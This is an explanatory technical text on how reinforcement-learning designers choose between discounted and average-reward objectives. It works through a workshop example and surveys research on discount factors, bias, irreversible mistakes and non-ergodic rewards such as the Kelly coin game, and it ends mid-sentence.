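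This conclusion depends on the unusual reward. Raising γ also raises the reward for going back, so each discount factor defines a different task. In a real environment, changing γ doesn't change the rewards.

If we fix the payment at 0.99, the agent switches from looping to leaving when γ rises above about 0.9967, where γ + γ² = 1.99. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth −1 and leaving −1.99, so the agent still loops. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about −5.5 and leaving about −2, so the agent leaves. Blackwell's result predicts this switch, since looping has a negative average reward and leaving has an average of 0.

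The example shows that no single discount factor is safe for every task. If the reward for going back were 0.9999, the agent would leave only if γ were above 0.99997.

Yin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much total return a policy can lose through discounting. It has three terms:

loss ≤ 2L√(ξ(1 − γ)M) · ℓ^(1/4) + 2L√(ξℓ) + 2L√ξ(1 − γ)M

L is the length of the longest possible trajectory, and M is a limit on the size of the learned values. The training error ℓ is the mean squared difference between the learned values and their targets. ξ is at least 1 and grows when the training data cover some behaviours poorly. Perfect training makes ℓ zero, which removes the first two terms and leaves the third, which limits the specification gap.

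This limit is often too loose to be useful. If trajectories last up to 1,000 steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in total return by more than 2,000. With the smallest M that is sure to cover the true values, and with ξ = 1, the third term is 2,000 · (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰). At γ = 0.99 this is still practically 2,000, so the limit adds no information. At γ = 0.9999 it is about 190. The limit is therefore informative only when 1/(1 − γ) is well above the length of a trajectory, and it gives no information for an endless task.

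Yin and colleagues propose changing what the agent receives instead of raising γ. One way is to assign a value to the end of an episode, which most software sets to zero. In the looping example, giving the exit a value of 2/γ makes leaving the better choice. The value should be low when all rewards are positive and stakeholders want the episode to last, and high when all rewards are negative. The proven safe ranges depend on transition probabilities that designers seldom know, and for negative rewards the proof guarantees only that the agent avoids the worst policy.

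Getting this value wrong can seriously harm learning. CartPole is a simulated balancing task that gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. When the researchers deliberately set the final value slightly too high, one algorithm learned to let the pole fall within ten steps.

Their other remedy adjusts the recorded rewards. The program assigns past trajectories new discounted returns that rank them in the same order as their total returns. It then spreads the correction evenly over each trajectory's rewards. In tests on a simulated lunar lander and two walking robots, this clearly improved the results at γ = 0.97. On the lander, the results became comparable to those at γ = 0.99.

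With trajectories of up to 8,000 steps, the adjusted version with a discount factor of 0.99 also beat ordinary training at 0.999. These results are averages over five runs per setting. However, the method evaluates whole trajectories, so where chance plays a large role, it may credit actions with a success they didn't cause.

### Why a lower discount factor can still train a better policy

Algorithms often do worse when γ is very close to 1, even though such a value best matches the objective of stakeholders who don't discount. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, failed on a fixed-length task once γ exceeded 0.99, even though the task's total return was finite. The paper suggests that every practical algorithm has a highest feasible discount factor. Its method learns a substitute reward so that an agent with a short horizon earns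 a high undiscounted total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

In Yin and colleagues' tests with γ set to 0.999, the simulated robots often kept going for longer but still scored poorly. The discounted returns exceeded 1,000, and the researchers think the neural network could not fit such large values accurately enough to rank them.

Limited data are another reason to use a lower γ. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues study agents that estimate a model of their environment from data and then plan with it. They show that planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the estimated transitions do not affect the agent's choices. As γ rises, more policies could be the best under some possible estimate, so it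 is easier to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data. This is overfitting, as happens when a statistical model has too many parameters.

A lower γ also gives less weight to real future rewards, so there is a trade-off. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates the result, noting that intermediate discount factors worked best and that the best value rose as the agent had more data.

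Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, make the link to statistics exact for temporal-difference learning, the family of methods to which Q-learning belongs. Statisticians often fight overfitting by adding a penalty for large parameters, a technique called regularisation. Amit and colleagues prove that learning the value of a fixed policy with a lower factor γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as learning with the intended factor γₑ, if one adds the penalty

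λ · V(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

and rescales the rewards and the learning rate. V(s) is the estimated value of state s. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, for example, λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls all estimates towards zero and so dampens accidental differences between states.

The experiments on lowering the discount factor γ used 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds with 16 cells and an intended factor of 0.99. When data were scarce, a lower γ gave clearly more accurate values, and an ordinary penalty on the parameters helped about as much. Both methods worked better when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved so slowly between parts of the environment that a short record represented the whole poorly. In larger problems with neural networks, the two methods sometimes gave different results. A designer who lowers γ only to prevent overfitting could therefore try an explicit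 penalty first, because it doesn't change how the training objective weights rewards over time.

The best discount factor also depends on the rest of the training setup and on how success is measured. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to steer a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves candidate solutions by mutation and recombination. The algorithm searched for a hidden string of n bits, and after each guess it received the number of correct bits. Each round, the agent chose how many candidates to generate. Its reward was the number of newly correct bits minus the number of guesses used.

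At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps. A good policy needed about 67 steps for 50 bits and about 150 for 100 bits. The researchers suspected that this was why agents did well on the 50-bit problem and poorly on the 100-bit one, so they tried five discount factors. The results below are for DDQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, on the 100-bit problem. Runtime is the average number of guesses per bit for the best policy found. The learning score is an area under the learning curve, and it is low when the agent found good policies early in training and kept them. Lower is better in every column.

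| γ | Runtime, scaled reward | Learning score, scaled reward | Runtime, shifted reward | Learning score, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.706 | 4.393 | 6.718 | 4.394 |
| 0.99 | 5.836 | 3.638 | 5.444 | 0.343 |
| 0.995 | 5.762 | 1.826 | 5.533 | 3.023 |
| 0.9998 | 5.397 | 1.038 | 5.607 | 4.219 |
| 1 | 5.402 | 1.278 | 5.630 | 4.263 |

The scaled reward is the original divided by n. The shifted reward adds a negative constant, which the program estimates from early data, to make the agent explore more. The scaled reward with γ = 0.9998 ranks best on runtime, while the shifted reward with γ = 0.99 ranks best on learning score by a wide margin. Someone who can do many training runs and needs only one good policy would choose the first combination, and someone who has to rely on a single run would probably choose the second.

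With the shifted reward, raising γ above 0.99 made results worse. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the constant shifts the learned values too far when γ is close to 1, since a constant b adds up to b/(1 − γ) over infinitely many steps. Another reason may be that these tasks are episodic, so the shift also changes the objective, as it did in the maze. A negative constant penalises every round of the search, but runtime is measured in guesses, and the number of guesses can vary widely between rounds.

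Raising γ did not make PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, as fast as a rule theorists had derived by hand. With the original reward, PPO's runtime for 100 bits was between 6.26 and 6.67 at all five settings of γ, with no clear trend. With the scaled reward, it improved to 5.969 at γ = 1, still slightly worse than the rule's 5.934. The returns PPO learns from varied far more without discounting, which makes its updates less reliable.

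Samiei and colleagues found similar differences between tasks in small grid worlds, although they scored every agent on its undiscounted return. Agents collecting 40 scattered items did best with effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps. In a task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. The best γ also rose when rewards were rarer or further apart. In the collecting task, the agent's state contained only its position and direction, not which items it had taken. Its long-range predictions may therefore have been poor, which would favour a short horizon.

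One approach learns with several discount factors at once and uses a small network to set the weight of each one in each state. Over a sequence of three tasks, this earned between 36 and 40 of 40 possible points. But in the last task, in about half of the runs, the network put most weight on discount factors that did worse when used alone.

### Keeping the two discount factors apart

So far, γ has been used both to describe how much stakeholders care about later rewards and as a setting that helps an algorithm learn well. Knox advises designers to treat these as two separate numbers. The problem's discount factor is part of the task. It determines how policies rank, and anyone who evaluates a policy should use it. The algorithm's discount factor is a setting, like the learning rate. It is no higher than the problem's and, in the deep-learning papers Knox has seen, is usually at most 0.99.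 Lowering it makes training more stable but moves the algorithm's objective further from the task.

Knox recommends a discount factor of 1 in the problem definition for every episodic task, because the sum of rewards is finite without discounting, people don't seem to judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. Whether the algorithm discounts is a separate decision. For continuing tasks, Knox considers discounting undesirable but seemingly necessary, and repeats an argument by Naik and colleagues that a discounted continuing task may have no best policy when a neural network has to approximate the policy.

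For the workshop, the problem's discount factor is 1 throughout the owner's three-year horizon, or 0.99974 per day if capital costs 10% a year. The designers can then train with several values of the algorithm's discount factor, γ, and compare the resulting policies by three-year profit. If the machine is available and training is perfect, an agent that doesn't know the end date would earn 1,095 with γ = 0.8, 2,180 with γ = 0.99 and 2,650 with γ = 0.999.

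Runs that use different discount factors can't be compared by their own discounted returns. The policy of large orders without the machine has a return of 191 at γ = 0.99 and 1,991 at γ = 0.999, although the owner's income is the same. The second return is higher only because later payments have larger weights.

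## Using long-run average reward instead

Large orders earn the workshop 2 a day whatever the discount factor. If the designers train on the average reward, they don't need a discount factor and so can't set one too low. But the average reward ignores some things the owner cares about, including any loss that happens only at the start.

### Average reward as shares of time

In the long run, a policy spends a certain share of its time in each state. These shares form the policy's stationary distribution, d(s). The average reward is the mean reward r(s) in each state, weighted by that state's share:

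ρ(π) = Σ d(s) · r(s), summed over all states s

With only large orders, the bench passes through ten states per order and spends a tenth of all days in each. Only the last state brings a reward, which is 20, so the average reward is 20/10 = 2 a day.

A state that the agent visits a few times and then never again has a share of zero. Textbooks call such a state transient, and its rewards have no effect on ρ.

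### What a discounted value consists of

The average reward is also part of every discounted value. If V(s) is a policy's discounted return from state s, then

V(s) = ρ/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

The term h(s) is the bias, which is how much more or less the policy earns in total by starting in s than it would have earned at its average rate from the first day. The error e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell published this expansion in 1962.

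A workshop that starts with a free bench and takes only large orders is 2 behind its average rate after one day and 18 behind after nine. The payment on the tenth day makes up the difference. The workshop is 9 behind on average over the cycle, so the bias is −9. For small orders the bias is −2.

| γ | Orders | ρ/(1 − γ) | Bias | Error | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | small | 5 | −2 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
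| 0.8 | large | 10 | −9 | 2.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.99 | small | 100 | −2 | 0.00 | 98.00 |
| 0.99 | large | 200 | −9 | 0.08 | 191.08 |

At γ = 0.8, large orders lead by 5 on the average-reward term, but their lower bias and higher error term make the overall lead slightly negative. At γ = 0.99, the lead on that term is 100, while the biases are the same. Raising γ therefore makes a discounted objective behave more like the average reward.

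### Does discounting define an objective at all?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting, as researchers usually define it, gives no objective to maximise in a continuing task. Under that definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, because each may have a higher return than the other from some states.

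The missing rankings don't matter if the agent can use any policy, since Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus showed in 1959 that some policy is best from every state at once. But a neural network of limited size can't represent every policy, and it usually can't represent that one. Among the policies it can represent, there may be none that is best from every state.

For example, suppose the workshop's agent can't tell odd days from even days, so it has to do the same work every day. Polishing earns 2 on odd days only, and repairs earn 3 on even days only. With γ = 0.5, the returns are as follows.

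| Work | Return from an odd day | Return from an even day | Mean of the two | Mean × (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| Repairs | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

Polishing is better when starting on an odd day and repairs are better when starting on an even day, so neither policy ranks above the other. Mixing the two at random doesn't help, because the returns of any mixture lie between those of the two policies.

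To rank the policies, we must decide how much each starting state counts. Naik and colleagues consider weighting the states by the share of time the policy spends in them. In the example, each kind of day has a weight of one half, and the last column shows the result multiplied by 1 − γ. These figures, 1 and 1.5, are exactly the average rewards.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, show why this holds for every γ below 1. The return from a state is the reward there plus γ times the return from the next state. If the current state follows the stationary distribution, so does the next one, and the mean return M is the same for both. Hence M = ρ + γM, or (1 − γ)M = ρ, so the discount factor does not affect the ranking of policies.

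Not every discounted algorithm maximises the average reward. Q-learning compares returns from the agent's current state, not their mean over all states. In the workshop at γ = 0.8, the mean discounted return over all days of the cycle is 5 for small orders and 10 for large ones. But the agent chooses only when the bench is free, and from that state the return is 3.05 for small orders and 3.01 for large ones, so it takes small orders.

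An obvious reply to Naik and colleagues is to fix a distribution of starting states and score each policy by its expected discounted return from that distribution, so that any two policies can be compared. Many algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters directly already maximise this objective.

Naik and colleagues answer that such an objective gives too much weight to the early part of a task that never ends. The agent may never return to its starting states, and later states may be very different. For instance, if the workshop opens on an odd day, polishing ranks first at γ = 0.5, even though it earns a third less per day than repairs in the long run.

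This answer shows that the objective can fit the task poorly, but the paper's title goes too far in claiming that there is no objective. An owner who borrows money at 10% a year and opens on a known date wants the highest discounted return from that date. The criticism is stronger when designers discount only to keep the sums finite. Even then, a high enough γ can resolve the conflict, as any γ above 2/3 does in this example. However, designers of a real system seldom know how high γ needs to be.

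### What the average leaves out

Suppose one policy earns nothing for 1,000 days and then 2 a day, while another earns 1.9 a day from the start. The slow starter has the higher long-run average reward, but its total earnings are behind for 20,000 days, or nearly 55 years. Over the owner's three years, it earns 190 and the other policy earns about 2,080.

The slow starter's bias is −2,000, since it misses a reward of 2 a day for 1,000 days, and the steady policy's bias is 0. Dividing the difference in bias by the difference in average reward gives the time the slow starter takes to catch up, which is 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 days. Designers can do this calculation for any two policies and compare the result with the period that matters to the stakeholders.

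Similarly, installing the machine that raises the price of a large order from 20 to 25 increases the average reward from 2 a day to 2.5, so installing it is better by this measure whether the workshop has to close for 30 days or for 30 years.

A partial remedy is bias-optimality, which selects the policies with the highest bias from among those with the highest average reward. Schneckenreither gives an example with two loops of two steps each. One gives a reward of 2 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. Both average 1 per step, but their biases are 0.5 and −0.5, so bias-optimality selects the loop that gives the reward sooner.

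Bias matters only when policies tie on average reward. If the steady policy also earned 2 a day, its higher bias would rule out the slow starter. But the steady policy earns only 1.9 a day, so the slow starter ranks higher regardless of bias.

Policies can also tie on bias. Arthur Veinott defined a series of stricter criteria in 1969 to deal with this. A policy π* is n-discount-optimal if, for every other policy π and every state s,

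the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (V*(s) − V(s))/(1 − γ)ⁿ is at least 0

where V* and V are the discounted returns of π* and π. Setting n = −1 gives the highest average reward and n = 0 adds the highest bias. Higher values of n compare later terms of the expansion, and a large enough n gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, a discount factor in the right range achieves the same result without going through the series.

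Average reward can't distinguish between policies when the process ends. If the workshop closes for good after three years and earns nothing afterwards, every policy has a long-run average reward of 0. A policy's bias then equals its total reward, which is what the owner wanted to maximise.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, each policy has had one average reward, regardless of where the agent starts. This may not be true if a decision can lock the agent into one part of the environment. Suppose a retailer offers the workshop a permanent contract that restricts it to making small orders. If the workshop signs, it earns 1 a day from then on. If it doesn't, it can earn 2 a day.

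Once the workshop signs, it can reach only the contract's states. A set of states that the agent can't leave and keeps revisiting is called a closed class. A problem is unichain if every policy has exactly one closed class, and multichain if some policy has more than one.

Many average-reward methods learn a single number ρ together with a bias for each state, using the equation

h(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of r(s, a) − ρ + E[h(s′)]

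where s′ is the next state. Following the best actions around a loop brings the agent back to the same bias, so the rewards along the loop must average ρ. Under the contract this requires ρ = 1, and outside it ρ = 2. No single number satisfies both.

The classical solution lets the best average reward g(s) depend on the state and uses two equations:

g(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of E[g(s′)]

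g(s) + h(s) = the highest value, over the actions that achieve this maximum, of r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]

For a workshop that has not yet signed, signing lowers g from 2 to 1, while taking an order keeps it at 2. The equation for g therefore rules out signing, and the equation for h is then used to compare small and large orders.

In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) present learning algorithms for such problems. Their basic algorithm divides the states into regions within which the agent can get from any state to any other. It simultaneously learns the best average reward in each region and whether to stay there or leave for another. They prove that it eventually finds a policy with the highest average reward from every starting state.

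The algorithm needs a map of which states each action can lead to, though not the probabilities. It also needs data from all relevant regions. A single run may not provide this, because an agent that tries signing the contract can't collect any more data about operating without it. The designers would need a simulator or several runs. Yu and Heidt note that the basic algorithm can perform poorly early on, before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. Two extended versions consistently did better in their preliminary experiments, and one is designed for near-bias-optimality.

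Average reward can also be too strict about irreversible accidents. Suppose large orders need a varnish that carries a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 of a fire that closes the workshop for good. A fire is certain to happen eventually, so large orders have an average reward of 0 and rank below small orders, which earn 1 a day. Over three years, however, large orders would earn about 2,060 on average, compared with 1,095 for small ones. An owner might refuse the risk for other reasons, but under average reward large orders would rank lower however small the risk was.

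Discounting handles these cases more easily. Dewanto and Gallagher note that its theory holds whether or not mistakes can be undone, so designers can use it without knowing the environment's structure.

### Reward per day or per decision

An average also depends on the unit it is taken over, such as orders or days. Suppose the price of a large order falls to 8. It still takes ten days, and a small order still pays 5 in five days. Large orders earn more per order, but they earn only 0.8 per day compared with 1 for small orders, so a workshop that is never short of customers should take small orders.

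The mistake is easy to make because average reward is normally defined per step. If the designers treat each order as one step, an algorithm that correctly maximises this average takes the large orders. A test at the original price of 20 wouldn't reveal the problem, because large orders are better there both per order and per day.

The long-run average reward per day is the mean payment per order divided by the mean number of days per order. If a coin toss chooses between the two sizes, this is 6.5/7.5, or about 0.87 a day. Averaging the daily rates of 1 and 0.8 would give 0.9, which is too high because a large order takes twice as many days as a small one.

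Semi-Markov methods, which handle decisions of varying length, can use this average directly. They reduce each payment by ρ times the number of days the order takes, which is what the workshop could have earned in that time. With ρ = 1, the small order scores 5 − 5 = 0 and the large one 8 − 10 = −2. Schneckenreither mentions the use of semi-Markov methods in inventory control and machine maintenance, but prefers fixed time steps because firms usually make these decisions daily.

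Designers face the same choice when they convert an episodic task into a continuing one. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a reset step from the end of each episode to the start of the next, because agents usually run for many episodes. The average reward is then the mean return per episode divided by the mean number of steps per episode. Suppose one policy wins 90% of its games and takes 100 steps per game, including the reset, while another wins 80% and takes 50. Their average rewards are 0.009 and 0.016 wins per step, so the second policy ranks first even though it loses more often. That ranking suits someone who wants as many wins as possible in a day, but not someone who will play only one game.

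### A grid and a queue

Schneckenreither's ARA-DRL algorithm estimates the average reward ρ separately and learns only what remains of each state's value after subtracting ρ/(1 − γ). It learns these values with two discount factors. It chooses actions using the values from the higher factor. When those are nearly equal, it uses the values from the lower factor, 0.8 in these tests, to favour earlier rewards.

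On the workshop problem, ARA-DRL needed 1 million steps, about a tenth of what Q-learning needed at γ = 0.99. It estimated the average reward at 1.999 and the value of a large order at −8.8, close to the true bias of −9. Both algorithms estimated the value of the large order to be 4.56 higher than that of the small one.

Schneckenreither then tested both algorithms on two harder problems. In the first, an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells. Each move earns a random reward between 0 and 8, minus 1 if the agent moves into the outer wall. The agent earns 10 in the goal cell and then restarts in a random cell. The best policy takes the shortest route to the goal and averages a reward of 5.2 per step and one visit to the goal every five steps.

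The other problem is a queue in front of a single server. On average, jobs arrive as fast as the server can process them, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a job brings a reward, but waiting jobs cost money. Accepting jobs up to a limit of two gives the best possible average reward, 30 per step, and so does a limit of three. The limit of three is also bias-optimal because it brings in rewards earlier.

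The results are means over 40 repetitions, with learning switched off during evaluation.

| Algorithm and main discount factor | Grid: reward per step | Grid: steps to the goal | Queue: reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA-DRL, 0.99 | 5.19 | 5.04 | 26.83 |
| ARA-DRL, 0.999 | 5.19 | 5.06 | 29.77 |
| ARA-DRL, 1 | 5.19 | 5.06 | 29.88 |
| Q-learning, 0.5 | 3.02 | 9,999 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning, 0.99 | 3.44 | 7,662 | 0.45 |
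| Q-learning, 0.999 | 3.39 | 7,379 | 0.33 |

Each grid evaluation lasted only 10,000 steps, so Q-learning rarely reached the goal. At γ = 0.5 it earned an average reward of about 3 per step, which is what an agent earns by constantly walking into a wall.

These failures are an optimisation gap, because Q-learning failed to maximise a discounted objective that had the right best policy. Every move on the grid earns 4 on average unless the agent hits a wall, and only the goal earns more, so the shortest route is best at every γ above 0.

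According to Schneckenreither, this happens because Q-learning raises the values of frequently visited states first, which makes the agent visit them even more. In one run at γ = 0.99, the values around one corner were close to 400 after a million steps, while the goal's value was only about 100. Earning 4 per step forever gives a value of 400 at this discount factor, and the best policy has a value of about 520.

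The comparison has other limits. Both problems are small enough for the algorithms to store a separate value for each action in each state, and Q-learning is the only competitor. ARA-DRL also treats nearly equal values as ties, which Q-learning did not do in the main comparison. When Schneckenreither gave Q-learning the same rule on the queue, Q-learning found the policy with a limit of two jobs, which also averages 30. So at least part of the difference on the queue came from how the algorithms handled near-ties. With a main discount factor of 0.99, ARA-DRL missed the best queue policy in 12 of the 40 repetitions.

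### Average-reward methods in practice

The easiest way to benefit from average rewards is to add reward centring to a discounted algorithm, which means subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect in *Reward Centering* with a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 once per lap. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the largest state value from 6.15 to 101.01. With centring, it only falls from 1.15 to 1.01. In their tests on a queueing problem, Q-learning with centring still worked well when γ was very close to 1.

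The estimate of the average reward must be roughly accurate. If the agent learns about one policy while following another, a simple running average measures the reward of the policy it follows. In one test, the policy being learned about earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled at about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, an error of this size shifts every value by 25. Naik and colleagues therefore also propose updating the estimate with the same error signal that updates the values.

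Centring makes a higher γ practical, but it doesn't correct a γ that is too low. At γ = 0.8 the workshop's agent would still choose small orders.

The method also helps with neural networks. In tests on simulated robots, Wan and colleagues found that centring raised the reward per step by an average of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

Other algorithms maximise the average reward directly. Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. TRPO's theory guarantees a minimum improvement per update, but this guarantee becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross derived a new guarantee that depends on how quickly the agent moves between states. If it moves slowly, a small change in the policy can greatly change where the agent spends its time, so updates have to be smaller. Their version clearly outperformed TRPO on the hardest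 simulated robots.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, did the same for soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards the agent for varied behaviour. They did so partly because the discounted algorithm does badly on a simulated swimming robot at the usual γ of 0.99 and succeeds only after careful tuning. The new algorithm did better than three earlier average-reward methods on standard benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't show whether it would also beat a well-tuned discounted algorithm. Because of the bonus for variety, the new algorithm doesn't maximise the plain average reward.

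Adamczyk and colleagues note that few average-reward algorithms for neural networks exist yet. Their theory assumes that the agent can always return to any state, which rules out permanent mistakes. Continuing tasks can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the objective. Researchers often use soft actor-critic to train robots that the software returns to a starting position after a fixed time, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) investigates why the algorithm performs poorly without these resets.

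The theory is less complete than for discounting. With discounting, each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without it, errors need not shrink this way, and the biases are not unique, because the equation still holds if the same number is added to all of them. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that differences between the estimated values still converge exponentially if there is a single best policy and it leads to only one closed class. Their result applies to calculations with a known model of the environment, not to learning from experience.

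*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) presents an average-reward method that learns from experience. As problems get harder, the amount of data it needs grows about as slowly as it does for discounted methods. The method uses two independent runs of the same policy, and it evaluates a given policy without searching for a better one.

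In *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) look for better policies with a method that penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. The reference policy must move quickly through all parts of the environment. The penalty speeds up learning, most of all in environments with severe bottlenecks, but it also changes the objective. A stronger penalty can make learning faster while moving the resulting policy further from the one with the highest average reward.

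## Choosing what to average over: runs, time and people

Discounted and average-reward objectives both average over all possible runs, but the workshop's owner will experience only one. This makes little difference for ordinary orders, because payments add up and bad luck with one order doesn't reduce the price of the next, so good and bad luck largely cancel out over three years. The mean is a worse guide when gains and losses compound, or when one bad outcome is more than the owner can bear. It can also hide a loss that falls on the same group of people in every run.

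### A game with a rising mean and shrinking players

Suppose a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, gaining 50% of their wealth on heads and losing 40% on tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a toss, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a long run contains about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player therefore loses about 5.1% a toss, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

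After 100 tosses, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about 0.005 times the starting amount. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly 1 in 62,000 runs with at least 71 heads.

The player can do better by staking only a fraction F of current wealth on each toss. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

which is highest at F = 0.25. This is an instance of the Kelly criterion, a betting rule from 1956.

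| Stake | Typical growth per toss | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Chance of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one eighth | 0.5% | 1.86 | 1.59 | 18% |
| one quarter | 0.6% | 3.46 | 1.86 | 31% |
| one half | 0% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| everything | −5.1% | 131 | 0.005 | 86% |

An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything, however many tosses there are, while one that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth stakes a quarter. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so changes in log wealth add up like the workshop's payments, and luck averages out over one long run much as it does over many runs.

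A process is ergodic if its average over many runs at one moment equals its average over a long time in a single run. In this game, changes in log wealth are ergodic, but changes in wealth are not.

### What learning algorithms do with the game

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let PPO choose the stake. The agent started with 100 and trained for 100,000 episodes. They then ran each trained policy 100 times, with 1,000 tosses per run.

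| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in wealth after a learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

A specification gap mainly explains the first agent's ruin, since higher stakes do raise expected wealth. Imperfect training helped the typical player a little, because staking everything would have left a median wealth of about 10⁻²¹. The other two agents also fell short of their best policy, a constant stake of one quarter, which gives a median of about 49,800.

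The first agent's mean of 115 is misleading as well. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included a few enormous wins. Anyone who tests such a policy on a hundred runs will probably miss the wins that led the agent to this policy and get an unreliable estimate of the mean.

For the third agent, the program had to find a suitable transformation from data. It recorded one run and estimated how the size of the next change depends on current wealth. It then chose a function that makes the changes about equally variable at every level:

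h(x) = the integral of 1/√v(u) from 0 to x

where v(u) is the variance of the next change when wealth is u. In the coin game, a player with twice the wealth faces changes twice as large, so √v(u) is proportional to u and the integral gives a logarithm. (For exactly this case the integral has to start above 0.)

The results varied between training runs, and agents trained on transformed rewards sometimes learned never to bet. Agents trained with a standard risk-averse method, which applies an exponential function to the return, consistently learned never to bet. Never betting avoids ruin but gives up the available growth.

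Baumann and colleagues also tested the learned transformation on two common benchmarks with REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy after each complete episode. They changed the equipment between training and testing. When they doubled the length of the pole in CartPole, the transformed version did slightly better than the ordinary one. When they lengthened a link of a robot arm, the transformed version still reached its targets, while the ordinary version scored close to the minimum. These scores are averaged over five runs, and neither task multiplies rewards as the coin game does, so it isn't clear that the difference between averaging over time and averaging over runs explains the results.

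Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their objective is a weighted mix:

(1 − λ) · expected discounted return + λ · growth rate of a single run

The method estimates the growth rate by adding up the rewards from N consecutive steps and taking the Nth root, keeping the sign. On a simulated lunar lander, every positive λ tested beat the same algorithm with λ = 0, and on CartPole most did. Both the median and mean scores rose.

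The estimate only roughly approximates a growth rate. With N = 2, a rise in wealth from 100 to 125 counts as √25 = 5, and a rise from 1,000 to 1,250 counts as √250 = 15.8, although both are 25% increases. Sheng and Baumann chose a sum because a ratio of two negative totals would look like growth. The root also dampens large rewards, which may itself account for some of the improvement. Designers have to tune both λ and N.

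### When the two averages agree

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews when the mean over runs describes a single run. The two agree over a long enough time if rewards depend only on the latest step and the policy leads to a single closed class of states without repeating a rigid cycle. The coin game breaks the first condition because each reward depends on everything won so far. Adding wealth to the state fixes this but creates another problem, because wealth never settles into a stable distribution.

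Maximising the long-run average reward also leads to staking everything, because this objective takes the mean over runs before letting the time horizon grow.

The review opens with a delivery robot that earns 90 per trip on a direct route, where it has a 1% chance of being destroyed, and 80 on a safe one. The direct route has the higher mean for one trip, about 89, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. The mistake is to score one trip at a time, because the ordinary expected total favours the safe route once it covers enough trips. Over n trips, the direct route earns 8,910 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) on average and the safe route earns 80n, so the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip. In the coin game, by contrast, a longer horizon makes the mean more misleading.

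The review also describes a third remedy, temporal training, in which the agent faces the same choice many times within an episode, carries its wealth over, and learns from the whole path. Suppose the agent can refuse the coin game, and the chance of tails varies. It should refuse when that chance exceeds 56% if the goal is to maximize mean wealth, or 44% if the goal is to maximize growth rate. In the reviewed experiments, agents moved from the first kind of threshold towards the second. Researchers have so far tried all three remedies only in fairly simple environments, and nobody has a good measure of how far apart the two averages are in common benchmarks.

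### Is this just expected utility?

Ole Peters, who popularised the coin game, argues that economics has relied on the wrong average. He and others propose an alternative, ergodicity economics, which models people as maximising the long-run growth of their wealth. Many economists reply that expected utility theory already handles such cases. For example, an agent who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss.

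Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes the comparison exact for an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. With a standard family of utility functions, the best fraction to hold in shares is

(m − i)/(a · σ²)

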